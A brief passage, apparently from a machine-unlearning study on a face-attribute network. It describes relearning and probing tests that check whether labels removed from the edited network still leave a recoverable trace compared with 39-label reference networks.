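- Relearning from the same small number of labelled faces in the edited and the reference networks.

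If the probes did better on the edited network than on the 39-label references, that would show that training on the removed labels had left a trace. If they did equally well, they would have found no such trace, but anyone with access to the features might still be able to recover the attribute.
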